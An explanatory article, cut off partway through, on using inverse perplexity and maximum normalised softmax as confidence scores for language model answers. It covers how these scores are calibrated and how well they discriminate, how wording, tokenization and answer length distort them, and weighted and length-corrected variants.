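# Inverse perplexity and maximum normalised softmax as confidence scores for language model answers

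## What is a confidence score, and how is one judged?

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that is meant to be higher when an answer is more likely to be correct. A language model computes a probability for each small piece of text before adding it to its answer, and two simple scores use those probabilities directly. Inverse perplexity is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the pieces in the answer. The maximum normalised softmax, used for multiple-choice questions, is the largest of the listed options' probabilities after they are rescaled to sum to one.

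*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) lists two other ways to get a confidence score: asking the model to state its confidence in words, and sampling several answers to see how far they agree in meaning. Inverse perplexity and the maximum normalised softmax are attractive because they need only numbers the model has already computed.

### From logits to the probability of an answer

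The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens are roughly words; in other languages they tend to be smaller, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show the German word *Trägheit* ("inertia") splitting into three. At each step the model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

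$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{L(y;\,x)}}{\sum_{z \in V} e^{L(z;\,x)}}$$

Here *x* is the text so far, *V* is the vocabulary and *L(y; x)* is the logit of token *y*. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary and the opening "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The model picks a token, appends it to the text and computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next one. The probability of a whole answer then follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it:

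$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and the model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.8 and "Darwin" a probability of 0.95 after "Charles". The sequence probability of "Charles Darwin" is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Software usually stores the logarithm of each token's probability, called the token log-probability, and adds these logarithms instead of multiplying the probabilities. No factor exceeds one, so the product can only shrink as the answer gets longer, which is why inverse perplexity takes an average.

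Many systems divide the logits by a "temperature" before applying the softmax, to make the output more or less varied. This can change all these numbers without changing the model. In the toy example, "all" has probability 0.44 at a temperature of 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. A confidence score computed from temperature-adjusted probabilities therefore differs from one computed at temperature 1, even if the model writes the same words.

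The scored text can come from the model or from any other source. When the model generates an answer, the software can record the probability of each token as it is generated. For an existing answer, the software can feed the text to the model and record the probability of the actual next token at each position, even if another token was more probable. Developers train models in the same way, feeding in the correct text so far at every step, which is called "teacher forcing".

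A low score can mean different things depending on whether the model generated the answer or was given it. Under greedy decoding, each token in a generated answer is the one the model considered most probable at that point. A supplied answer may contain a token to which the model gave almost no probability. Researchers use both designs. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, had models generate a response greedily, then looked up the probability of the option letter in it. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, took several candidate answers per question, scored them and kept the highest score.

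### Likely text and correct answers

All of these probabilities concern which text comes next, but the user wants to know the chance that the answer is true. A model's main training rewards it for putting high probability on the next token of the training text, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that nothing in this procedure enforces truth. The two quantities are surely related, since on well-covered topics the true statement is often also the common one, but experiments are needed to find out how closely.

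A correct answer can get a low score because the probability is split among different wordings. "Darwin", "Charles Darwin" and "It was Charles Darwin" are all correct, so a model can put nearly all its probability on the right fact and still give each wording a modest probability. A wrong answer can also get a high score, which is worse for a user. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, notes that the tokens of a final answer can be highly likely given a wrong chain of reasoning. If the model has already written that 7 × 8 = 54, then "54" is a very probable final answer, and a score computed on the final answer alone will be high. The low probability, if there was one, may be at the earlier step where the model made the error.

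The phrase "the chance that this answer is true" is also odd, because Darwin either wrote the book or did not. Detommaso and colleagues observe that once the question and the answer are fixed, the answer's correctness may be fixed too, and then its probability of being correct can only be 0 or 1. Scores are therefore usually judged over groups of answers. A score of 0.8 is good if about 80% of all the answers that receive it are correct.

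Judging a confidence score requires correctness labels: 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Labelling multiple-choice answers is nearly mechanical, except that someone must decide how to label a response with no recognisable option (Plaut and colleagues count it as wrong). Free text is harder to label. Detommaso and colleagues labelled generated answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, by their word overlap with the answer key. When many different answers would be acceptable, researchers can use human raters or, more commonly now, another language model, ideally after comparing its judgements with those of human experts on a small sample, as Jurafsky and Martin describe. The labelling rule affects every figure about a confidence score. For example, if the rule rejects correct answers with unusual wording, the model will look more overconfident than it is.

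### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between score and frequency. Writing *s* for the score and *Y* for the correctness label, a score is calibrated if

$$P(Y = 1 \mid s = p) = p$$

for every value *p* that the score takes. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. Plaut and colleagues separate the two with a simple imaginary model that always scores 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. Its ranking is perfect: anyone who knew to draw a line at 0.85 could catch every error. It is also badly miscalibrated, because answers scored 0.8 ought to be correct 80% of the time and are never correct.

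Whether calibration or discrimination matters more depends on how the score is used. If a score is calibrated, a system that answers only when the score is above 0.95 will be wrong on at most 5% of the questions it answers, without anyone tuning the threshold. A useful threshold may well exist for a score that only discriminates, but finding it takes some labelled questions. A person who reads "80%" next to an answer needs the score to be calibrated, because a single score doesn't show how that answer ranks against others.

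The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of correct answers that score above a threshold against the share of wrong answers that do, over all thresholds. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) offer a rough scale on which 0.7 to 0.8 is fair, 0.8 to 0.9 is good and anything under 0.6 is a failure, though they call it debatable and imprecise.

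Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration by sorting answers into bins of similar scores, taking the gap between the mean score and the accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The choice of bins affects the result. Some researchers divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal widths, while Plaut and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. If a bin contains both overconfident and underconfident scores, their errors can cancel out and not show up in the ECE.

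The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the label, so lower is better. It does not require binning, and it reflects both calibration and discrimination.

To see how the measures behave, suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Five answers have a confidence score of 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five have a score of 0.6, and two of those are right.

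- **AUROC.** There are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer scores higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2. That gives (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.
- **ECE.** The answers at 0.9 have an accuracy of 0.8, a gap of 0.1. The answers at 0.6 have an accuracy of 0.4, a gap of 0.2. Each group is half of the total, so the ECE is 0.15.
- **Brier score.** Four errors of 0.1, one of 0.9, two of 0.4 and three of 0.6, squared and averaged over the ten answers, come to 0.225.

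The Brier score splits exactly into two parts. Take all the answers with the same score *s*, and let *a* be the fraction of them that are correct. For each answer the difference *Y* − *s* equals (*Y* − *a*) + (*a* − *s*). When one squares this and averages over the group, the cross term vanishes, because *Y* − *a* averages to zero. What remains is *a*(1 − *a*), the variance of correctness within the group, plus (*a* − *s*)², the squared calibration error. Averaging over all the groups gives

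$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\big[(a - s)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[a(1 - a)\big]$$

In the example, the squared calibration error is 0.025, the average of 0.1² and 0.2². The remaining variance is 0.2, the average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.4 × 0.6. The two add up to 0.225, as expected.

The table compares this score with three alternatives for the same ten answers. ECE here uses one bin for each distinct score.

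| Scores given to the ten answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Squared calibration error | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (four right, one wrong) and 0.6 (two right, three wrong) | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.200 |
| The same two groups, rescored 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 for every right answer, 0.8 for every wrong one | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.262 | 0.262 | 0 |

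Setting each group's score to its accuracy removes the calibration error without changing the ranking, though the fit would be less exact on ten new questions. Giving every answer a score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. Plaut's imaginary model, in the last row, has the best ranking but the worst Brier score. That Brier score is entirely calibration error, and changing 0.9 to 1 and 0.8 to 0 would reduce it to zero. The original scores also have a better Brier score than the constant 0.6, even though they are less well calibrated. Detommaso and colleagues warn that the model with the lower squared error may be the less calibrated of two.

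So it makes sense to treat constructing a score and calibrating it as separate tasks, as *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* does. If a raw score discriminates well but is poorly calibrated, labelled data can be used to correct the calibration. Poor discrimination is much harder to fix afterwards, because rescaling the scores without changing the order of the answers does not change the AUROC.

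### Where the two scores come from

Perplexity comes from speech recognition, which Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM worked on from the mid-1970s. The group also coined the term "language model". A recogniser has to find the sequence of words that best accounts for a recording. In Jelinek's formulation, it multiplies the probability of the sound given the words by the probability that someone would say those words. The language model supplies the second probability, using the chain rule above. In 1977 Jelinek, Mercer, Bahl and Baker proposed perplexity as a measure of how difficult a recognition task is. One can read it as the average number of words the recogniser has to choose between at each point.

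Perplexity later became a standard way to compare language models on a fixed text, where lower is better. When its inverse is used as a confidence score, the model is fixed instead, and the score is supposed to distinguish good answers from bad ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls sequence probability, often adjusted for length, the natural extension of classifier confidence to generated text, and notes that early calibration studies of transformers, the networks behind current language models, started with this measure.

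The maximum normalised softmax comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort an input into one of a fixed set of classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel asked whether the largest softmax probability could reveal a classifier's mistakes. The probability was poor when read directly as a confidence. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave an average of 86% to the class it chose when it was wrong, and 91% when the input was random noise. These figures were high partly because the exponential in the softmax turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Yet the probabilities were higher still when the classifier was right, and the AUROC for separating right from wrong was 0.97. The AUROC was 0.82 for a different classifier, which sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution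 Detection* (2021) described the method as a general-purpose baseline that is not trivial to beat.

A classifier's softmax covers only the possible classes, but a language model's covers its whole vocabulary. Most of that vocabulary is irrelevant to a question with options A to D, so the multiple-choice score rescales the softmax over those options. Detommaso and colleagues use this score and inverse perplexity as starting points for calibration. They credit inverse perplexity to the 1977 work and the multiple-choice score to a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, and describe both as heuristics with no calibration guarantees of their own.

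## What is inverse perplexity, and what does it assume?

For an answer of *n* tokens to a question *x*, inverse perplexity (the geometric mean of the token probabilities) is

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

Software computes inverse perplexity by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities and raising *e* to the power of that average. The result equals the *n*th root of the product of the *n* probabilities. Detommaso and colleagues average over the answer's tokens only, although the probability of each of those tokens also depends on the question. Perplexity is the reciprocal, so an inverse perplexity of 0.5 is a perplexity of 2, the value for a model that chooses between two equally likely tokens at every step.

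If an answer is a single token with a probability of 0.6, its inverse perplexity is also 0.6. Now suppose the model puts the same token in a short phrase with three more tokens, each with a probability of 0.99. The four logarithms are −0.511 and three times −0.010. Their average is −0.135, so the score rises to 0.87, while the sequence probability is 0.58. The doubt about the fact has not changed, since the token that decides it still has a probability of 0.6, but the three high-probability tokens raise the average.

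The score lies between the lowest and the highest token probability. A very improbable token lowers it much more than it would lower an ordinary average. If one token has a probability of 0.01 and three have 0.99, the ordinary average is 0.75 and the inverse perplexity is 0.31.

### A score, not a probability over answers

The probabilities of all possible answers of a given length must add up to 1, but their inverse perplexities can add up to more. For example, if a model has a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and always gives each a probability of 0.5, there are four possible two-token answers: AA, AB, BA and BB. Each has a sequence probability of 0.25, and these add up to 1. Each has an inverse perplexity of 0.5, the square root of 0.25, and these add up to 2. There are 1,024 possible ten-token answers, each also with an inverse perplexity of 0.5, so the total is 512.

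Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* about "length-normalised" probability, which is another name for inverse perplexity. They credit Malinin and Gales (2020) with popularising it as a way to compare the uncertainty of answers of different lengths. In principle, one could divide each score by the total over all possible answers, and *MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition of this kind. Nobody can compute that total for real text, and in the toy example it doubles with every extra token.

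Adding the sequence probabilities of two different complete answers gives the chance that the model writes one or the other, but adding their inverse perplexities does not. If "Paris" has an inverse perplexity of 0.7 and "It's Paris" has one of 0.8, the sum is 1.5, which can't be a probability. Similarly, an inverse perplexity of 0.87 for one answer doesn't mean that all the other answers have a combined probability of 0.13.

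### Choices that change the number

Two people can get different scores for the same words from the same model, depending on which tokens their software counts. In the earlier example, "Charles" had a probability of 0.8 and "Darwin" 0.95. The table adds other tokens that software might count.

| Tokens counted | Inverse perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Charles", "Darwin" | 0.87 |
| The same, plus an end marker at 0.99 | 0.91 |
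| The same, plus an end marker at 0.5 | 0.72 |
| "The author is" (three tokens at 0.99), "Charles", "Darwin" | 0.94 |

The end marker is a special token that the model produces to end its answer. Its probability is high if the answer is plainly complete, and low if the model could easily have continued with, for example, "in 1859". Template words such as "The author is" are usually easy to predict, so counting them tends to raise the score. An explanation can have many times more tokens than the answer, in which case the score mostly reflects the explanation. Scoring reasoning text has further problems.

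Anyone computing inverse perplexity also has to decide how to treat punctuation and word pieces. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a display that colours a model's uncertain words red. Its software drops punctuation and formatting tokens, then averages the log-probabilities of the pieces of each word, such as "un", "certain" and "ty", so that each word gets its own inverse perplexity. Averaging over words would then count "uncertainty" once, whereas the ordinary formula counts it three times, once for each piece.

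Temperature can affect both the recorded probabilities and the words that the model writes. Sampling sometimes takes a less probable token than greedy decoding would, so a sampled answer will usually have a lower score than the greedy answer to the same question. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, compute token-level scores on one greedy answer and use 20 sampled answers to measure agreement. Their sampler also discards all but the most probable tokens at each step. Software that records probabilities after such a cut, with the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one, will report higher numbers than software that records them before.

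The score also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a model gives a surname a probability of 0.6. If the tokenizer keeps the name whole, the score is 0.6. If it cuts the name into three pieces, and the second and third are certain given the first, the score rises to the cube root of 0.6, or about 0.84, even though the sequence probability is still 0.6.

For this reason alone, scores from models with different tokenizers are not comparable. Models also differ in how wordy their answers are and how extreme their probabilities are, and the differences can be large even within one family. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, tested the 7, 13 and 32 billion parameter versions of OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, on multiple-choice questions about academic topics from that data. The models answered 76%, 80% and 83% correctly, in order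 of size, but their mean length-normalised answer probabilities were 0.63, 0.30 and 0.57. A threshold of 0.5 chosen for the smallest model would probably reject most of the middle model's answers, even though the middle model is more accurate.

Even with these choices fixed, using inverse perplexity as confidence in an answer assumes that every token matters equally to whether the answer is correct, that the answer has only one natural wording, that familiar text is true, and that the model's uncertainty is not spread across several correct answers.

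### Deciding words and filler

Bakman and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Which planet is known as the Red Planet?" with "Mars is known as the Red Planet". Only "Mars" answers the question, and a model can predict the other words almost perfectly because they repeat the question. Inverse perplexity gives "Mars" the same weight as words like "the".

An answer with enough high-probability filler can score high even when the token that decides its meaning has a low probability. If the deciding token has a probability of only 0.1 and nineteen others have 0.99, the score is 0.88. A one-word answer with a probability of 0.6 scores lower, at 0.6, even though that word is six times as probable as the deciding token. How much this distorts scores on real questions depends partly on how answer lengths vary, which the next section covers.

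Filler words can also lower the confidence score of a good answer. In *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) asked a model for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume and got "density of an object". The word "of" accounted for a very large part of the measured uncertainty, probably because the answer could have stopped at "density". Any continuation was therefore unlikely, even though this one did no harm to the answer.

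To see how common this is, Duan and colleagues had a model with 13 billion parameters generate ten answers to each question in CoQA, a reading comprehension dataset. They deleted each token in turn and used a second model to measure how much the answer's meaning changed. They also computed each token's share of the answer's total negative log-probability. Most tokens made little difference to the meaning, but together they supplied most of the total. This does not show that a typical filler word is more uncertain than a typical key word, because the researchers added up the shares of all tokens with a similar effect on meaning, and filler words are far more numerous. But inverse perplexity depends on the total, so it hardly matters for this score whether filler words dominate because they are uncertain or because there are many of them.

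Weighting every token equally does no harm when the answer is a single token, and probably does little harm when every answer fills the same slot in the same sentence.

### One fact in several wordings

Hoche and colleagues use "The capital of France is Paris" and "It's Paris" to show that answers with the same content can get different token-level scores. The difference can be large. As an invented example, suppose a model starts its answer with "Paris" with probability 0.40, "The" with 0.35 and "It" with 0.25. If it starts with "The" or "It", the following words up to the city name each have probability 1, and the city is then "Paris" with probability 0.98 or "Madrid" with 0.02.

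| Answer | Sequence probability | Inverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| It's Paris | 0.245 | 0.63 |
| The capital of France is Paris | 0.343 | 0.84 |
| The capital of France is Madrid | 0.007 | 0.44 |

The model gives the correct fact a probability close to 1, yet the three correct answers score from 0.40 to 0.84. Their scores differ only because of how each answer opens and how many words the formula averages the opening's probability over. The wrong sentence scores higher than the correct single word. Sequence probability also varies with the wording, but here it at least scores the Madrid answer far below the others.

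A prompt that asks for only the name should help, because it leaves the model fewer ways to begin its answer. The problem remains when the name has variants, such as "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin".

### Familiar text and true text

High probability is a good guide to truth only if true statements are the ones that people repeat. Ye and colleagues tested part of this assumption by searching OLMo 2's training data and comparing questions about entities that appear often with questions about entities that appear exactly once. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 87% on the frequent entities to 54% on the rare ones, and the mean length-normalised answer probability fell by a similar amount, from 0.73 to 0.42. For the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 88% to 61%, but the mean probability fell only from 0.32 to 0.27.

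These averages over groups of questions show that models are both surer and more often right about familiar subjects, which favours using these scores. They are less suited to familiar falsehoods, such as the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about such misconceptions. Ielanskyi and colleagues left it out of their overall statistics because which answer dominates there depends on how developers selected and ordered the pretraining data. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but users may still ask about common myths.

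Familiarity can also produce a high score when nobody knows the answer. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, asked LLaMA-2 about the future of the universe and found a very high probability for its answer, although confidence should be low on an unsettled question. They attribute the high probability to the model having learned only one hypothesis.

The reverse error is to mark down text for being unusual. In *Confidence, Not Perplexity*, Parupudi (2025) tested GPT-4o mini on 99 creative prompts, such as a request to describe the colour blue to someone who is blind, and had it answer each at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.1. The low-temperature reply had the lower perplexity all 99 times. This is largely to be expected, since a higher temperature makes a model pick improbable tokens more often, and perplexity penalises those tokens. Temperature is also a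 crude proxy for creativity, and no human raters compared the replies. Still, prompts like this have no correct wording to be confident about, so a low confidence score doesn't mean the reply is faulty.

### Several right answers

When Ma and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 for the name of one president, the most probable first token of a name had a probability of only 0.377. Many names, such as Barack Obama and Abraham Lincoln, were correct, and the probability was split among them. Ma and colleagues point out that a low probability can therefore mean either "I do not know" or "I know more than one answer". If a question has two right one-token answers and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, its answer will always be correct but will score only 0.5.

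The answers here name different things, so this problem differs from having several wordings for one fact. A better prompt can remove the problem only by changing the question.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, using 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each. They kept the form of the questions fixed and varied the number of correct answers by changing a condition, such as the span of years in which a person won a given award. The results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct follow.

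| Right answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Mean confidence from perplexity (%) | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| Entropy of the first token | 1.22 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 1.68 |

Confidence fell even though the questions got easier. Entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread over the 20 most probable first tokens, rose. This suggests that the probability is split among alternatives from the first word of the answer.

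For this score and this model, mean confidence was above accuracy on all four kinds of question, although Wang and colleagues describe the general problem as underestimated confidence. The gap was about 30 percentage points for questions with one right answer and 9 for questions with six, so the fall in confidence brought the two averages closer together. But it made the score worse at separating right answers from wrong ones across question types. On questions with a single right answer, the perplexity score had an AUROC of 0.81, as good as any of the 15 existing methods in the comparison. When the researchers mixed all four kinds of question, the AUROC dropped to 0.74, because the model was more often right on the questions where its scores were lower.

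The same effect makes inverse perplexity hard to interpret on open-ended prompts. Parupudi found that mean perplexity rose from 1.06 on easy prompts to 1.27 on hard ones, which corresponds to inverse perplexities of about 0.95 and 0.79. The easy prompts had one factual answer, while the hard ones asked for things like arguments for and against the universal adoption of AI. Some of the drop surely occurred because the hard prompts had more good replies, regardless of how likely a bad reply was.

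### Weighted and worst-token variants

Several variants drop the equal weights. They replace the exponent 1/*n* with a weight *w* for each token, where the weights sum to one:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})^{\,w_t}$$

TokenSAR (Duan and colleagues) weights each token in proportion to how much deleting it changes the meaning. It reports the negative logarithm of the weighted product of token probabilities as a measure of uncertainty. MARS (Bakman and colleagues) divides half of the weight equally among all tokens and the other half according to relevance. To find the relevance, it masks one phrase at a time and uses a model trained to grade answers to measure how much worse the answer becomes. It masks whole phrases because words such as "William" and "Shakespeare" do not carry meaning separately.

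In this section's first example, the token that decided the answer had a probability of 0.6, and three filler tokens had 0.99 each. Plain inverse perplexity gives this answer a score of 0.87. TokenSAR gives it 0.60 if all the relevance belongs to the deciding token. MARS gives the deciding token a weight of 0.625 and each filler token 0.125, which produces a score of 0.72.

The evidence that relevance weights help is mixed. Duan and colleagues tested four chat models on two question sets, with five sampled answers per question. The average AUROC was 0.644 with equal weights and 0.678 with relevance weights. Sequence probability, which is not adjusted for length, reached 0.675, so most of the gain was available without weighting. Hoche and colleagues applied relevance weights to a related measure, average token entropy, and raised its mean AUROC from 0.640 to 0.678 over six models and six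 question sets. AUROC rose on five of the sets and fell on the sixth. Ielanskyi and colleagues ranked 14 uncertainty measures on question answering, averaging over several language-model judges of correctness. TokenSAR ranked in the top three in 6% of cases, compared with 12.5% for plain perplexity.

A simpler variant uses only the probability of the least likely token. It also relaxes the equal-weight assumption, and easy filler cannot dilute it, so the example scores 0.60 however many tokens at 0.99 surround the fact. It works if the least likely token is the one that matters. But that token may be "of" in "density of an object" or the opening word in "It's Paris", so harmless choices of wording affect this variant more than they affect the average. In the ranking by Ielanskyi and colleagues, it did exactly as well as perplexity.

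Other methods account for probability being split among several wordings or several right answers. Wang and colleagues sample 20 answers and add up their sequence probabilities, so that the split doesn't lower the confidence score. On the mixed questions this gave an AUROC of 0.77, against 0.74 for perplexity, but it requires generating 20 answers instead of one. Repeated answers count each time they occur, so the sum can exceed 1 and is useful only for ranking.

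Ma and colleagues use the logits directly. They argue that a model that has seen a question 3,000 times in training, with three common answers, should have larger logits for those answers than a model that has seen it three times, even though the softmax probabilities may be the same. But logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities as logits of 30 and 28 (0.88 and 0.12), so the method depends on training to keep the size of the logits meaningful. Ma and colleagues argue that training does this.

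None of these variants is designed to catch a common falsehood. If the training text repeats a myth often enough, the model will assign high probability to its key words and may do the same for its least likely token. The logits may well be large too.

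## Does dividing by answer length remove the effect of length?

Dividing by length removes the largest effect of length, but it often leaves a smaller one in the opposite direction. On some tasks, long answers are wrong more often, so dividing by length also discards useful information.

Sequence probability shrinks with every extra token. If each token has a probability of 0.95, the sequence probability is 0.60 for 10 tokens, 0.08 for 50 and 0.00004 for 200. A threshold that suits the short answers would reject the longest one, even though its tokens are just as probable. Inverse perplexity is 0.95 at all three lengths.

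Averaging removes the effect of length completely here only because every token is equally predictable. In real answers, the first few words tend to be the hardest to predict, since the model could begin in many ways and each word narrows what can follow. Suppose instead that the first token has a probability of 0.33 and every later token has a probability of 0.905.

| Tokens in the answer | Sum of negative log-probabilities | Sequence probability | Inverse perplexity |
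|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 80 | 9.0 | 0.0001 | 0.89 |

For *n* tokens the sum is 1 + 0.1*n*, a fixed 1 for the start of the answer plus 0.1 per token. Dividing by *n* gives 0.1 + 1/*n*, so the fixed part raises the average a lot for a short answer and hardly at all for a long one. As the answer gets longer, sequence probability falls and inverse perplexity rises, even though the later tokens all have the same probability.

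### Both biases in one experiment

In *Language Model Cascades*, Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) found both biases while studying cascades, which reduce computation by sending every question to a small model first and deferring to a large model only when the small model's confidence is low. Using FLAN-T5 models, released in 2022, they compared the sum and the average of the small model's token log-probabilities as confidence scores.

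On French-to-English translation, the sum mostly deferred long outputs, while the average deferred too many short ones. The researchers also found that the mean token probability rose with position in the output, as in the example above.

Some preference for deferring long outputs was justified. An ideal rule, based on how much better the large model's translation would be, also deferred longer outputs more often, though this tendency was weaker than with the sum. The small model's longest outputs were often plainly broken, with one repeating "a little bit" over and over.

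Gupta and colleagues compared the scores by plotting output quality against the share of questions deferred and measuring the area under the curve. For French-to-English translation, the area was 2.8% above that of random deferral with the sum and 1% below it with the average. But on TriviaQA, it was 13% below random deferral with the sum and 3.6% above with the average. Across all 17 datasets, the sum did better on nine, the average did better on four, and the two tied on four. The ties included yes/no questions and classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where outputs are so short that the two scores hardly differ.

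Deferral is a slightly indirect test of confidence, because deferring a question helps only if the large model does better on it. The TriviaQA questions with the lowest sequence probabilities may have been too hard for both models.

### Subtracting the effect of length

More recent models show the same pattern. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured it on translation, one-sentence news summaries (XSum) and school arithmetic problems (GSM8K). They fitted a straight line to uncertainty scores (high when confidence is low) against output length, using 2,000 examples from each dataset.

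On all three tasks, uncertainty based on sequence probability rose with length, while perplexity fell. For Llama 3.1 8B on four translation datasets from 2014, dividing by length left a much smaller effect in the opposite direction. The slopes on a normalised scale were between 0.33 and 0.52 for sequence probability and between −0.07 and −0.08 for perplexity.

Their remedy is to estimate the effect and subtract it. First they fit a line to the uncertainty scores *u* of a set of outputs, where *n* is the output's length:

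$$\hat{u} = \alpha n + \beta$$

This step needs no correctness labels. For a new output they compute its uncertainty score as usual, work out what the line predicts for its length, and keep the difference:

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - \hat{u}$$

A positive result means the model was less certain than usual for an output of that length. In the following invented example, *u* is the sum of the negative log-probabilities and the fitted line is 1 + 0.1*n*.

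| Answer | Tokens | *u* | Sequence probability | Inverse perplexity | Predicted *u* | Corrected *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2.1 | 0.122 | 0.81 | 2.0 | +0.1 |
| B | 40 | 4.5 | 0.011 | 0.89 | 5.0 | −0.5 |
| C | 40 | 5.5 | 0.004 | 0.87 | 5.0 | +0.5 |

After the correction, B is the most certain answer, followed by A and then C. Sequence probability ranks A first because it is short. Inverse perplexity ranks A last for the same reason, even below C, which is unusually uncertain for its length.

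If quality itself changes with length, removing the whole trend would remove useful information. For summaries and arithmetic, Vashurin and colleagues therefore use labelled outputs to fit a second line, which predicts quality from length, and subtract that prediction as well:

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - \hat{u} - \hat{q}, \qquad \hat{q} = \delta n + \gamma$$

Outputs of a length that usually goes with poor quality have a low predicted quality, so less is subtracted and their uncertainty stays higher.

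Translations and summaries have degrees of quality instead of being right or wrong, so the researchers could not use AUROC directly. They used the prediction-rejection ratio. To compute it, one discards outputs in order, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the mean quality of those that remain. The ratio compares the area under this curve with the areas for random discarding and for an ideal order that always discards the worst output first:

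$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

For example, take four translations with qualities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Discarding the worst first, which is the ideal order, raises the mean quality of the rest from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and then 0.9, an average of 0.75. Random discarding stays at 0.6 on average. A score that discards 0.3, then 0.7, then 0.5 gives means of 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.725. It gains 0.125 over random discarding, and the ideal order gains 0.15, so its ratio is 0.125 / 0.15, or 0.83. The ratio is 1 for a perfect score and 0 for one that does no better than random discarding.

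The table gives the average gain in this ratio after the correction. Translation has three figures because the researchers measured its quality in three ways.

| Uncertainty measure | Translation | Summaries | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on sequence probability | 0.09, 0.09, 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | 0.05, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The arithmetic column makes sense because longer solutions were wrong more often. Sequence probability already gave them lower confidence, so it gained nothing, while perplexity gave them higher confidence and gained a lot. For summaries, quality rose slightly with length, and sequence probability gained a little more than perplexity.

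The translation results rest on the assumption that quality does not depend on length. Vashurin and colleagues reasonably argue that the source sentence largely determines a translation's length. But more than half of the slopes they report for translation quality differ significantly from zero, and some are larger than perplexity's own slope. The assumption seems safe enough for correcting sequence probability, where the effect of length is several times bigger, but less safe for perplexity.

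### The case for leaving the probability alone

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue against dividing by length. They start from scoring rules, which assign a penalty to a predicted distribution based on the outcome. A scoring rule is "proper" if predicting the true distribution gives the lowest expected penalty. One can then define a model's uncertainty as the expected penalty when its own outputs are the outcomes.

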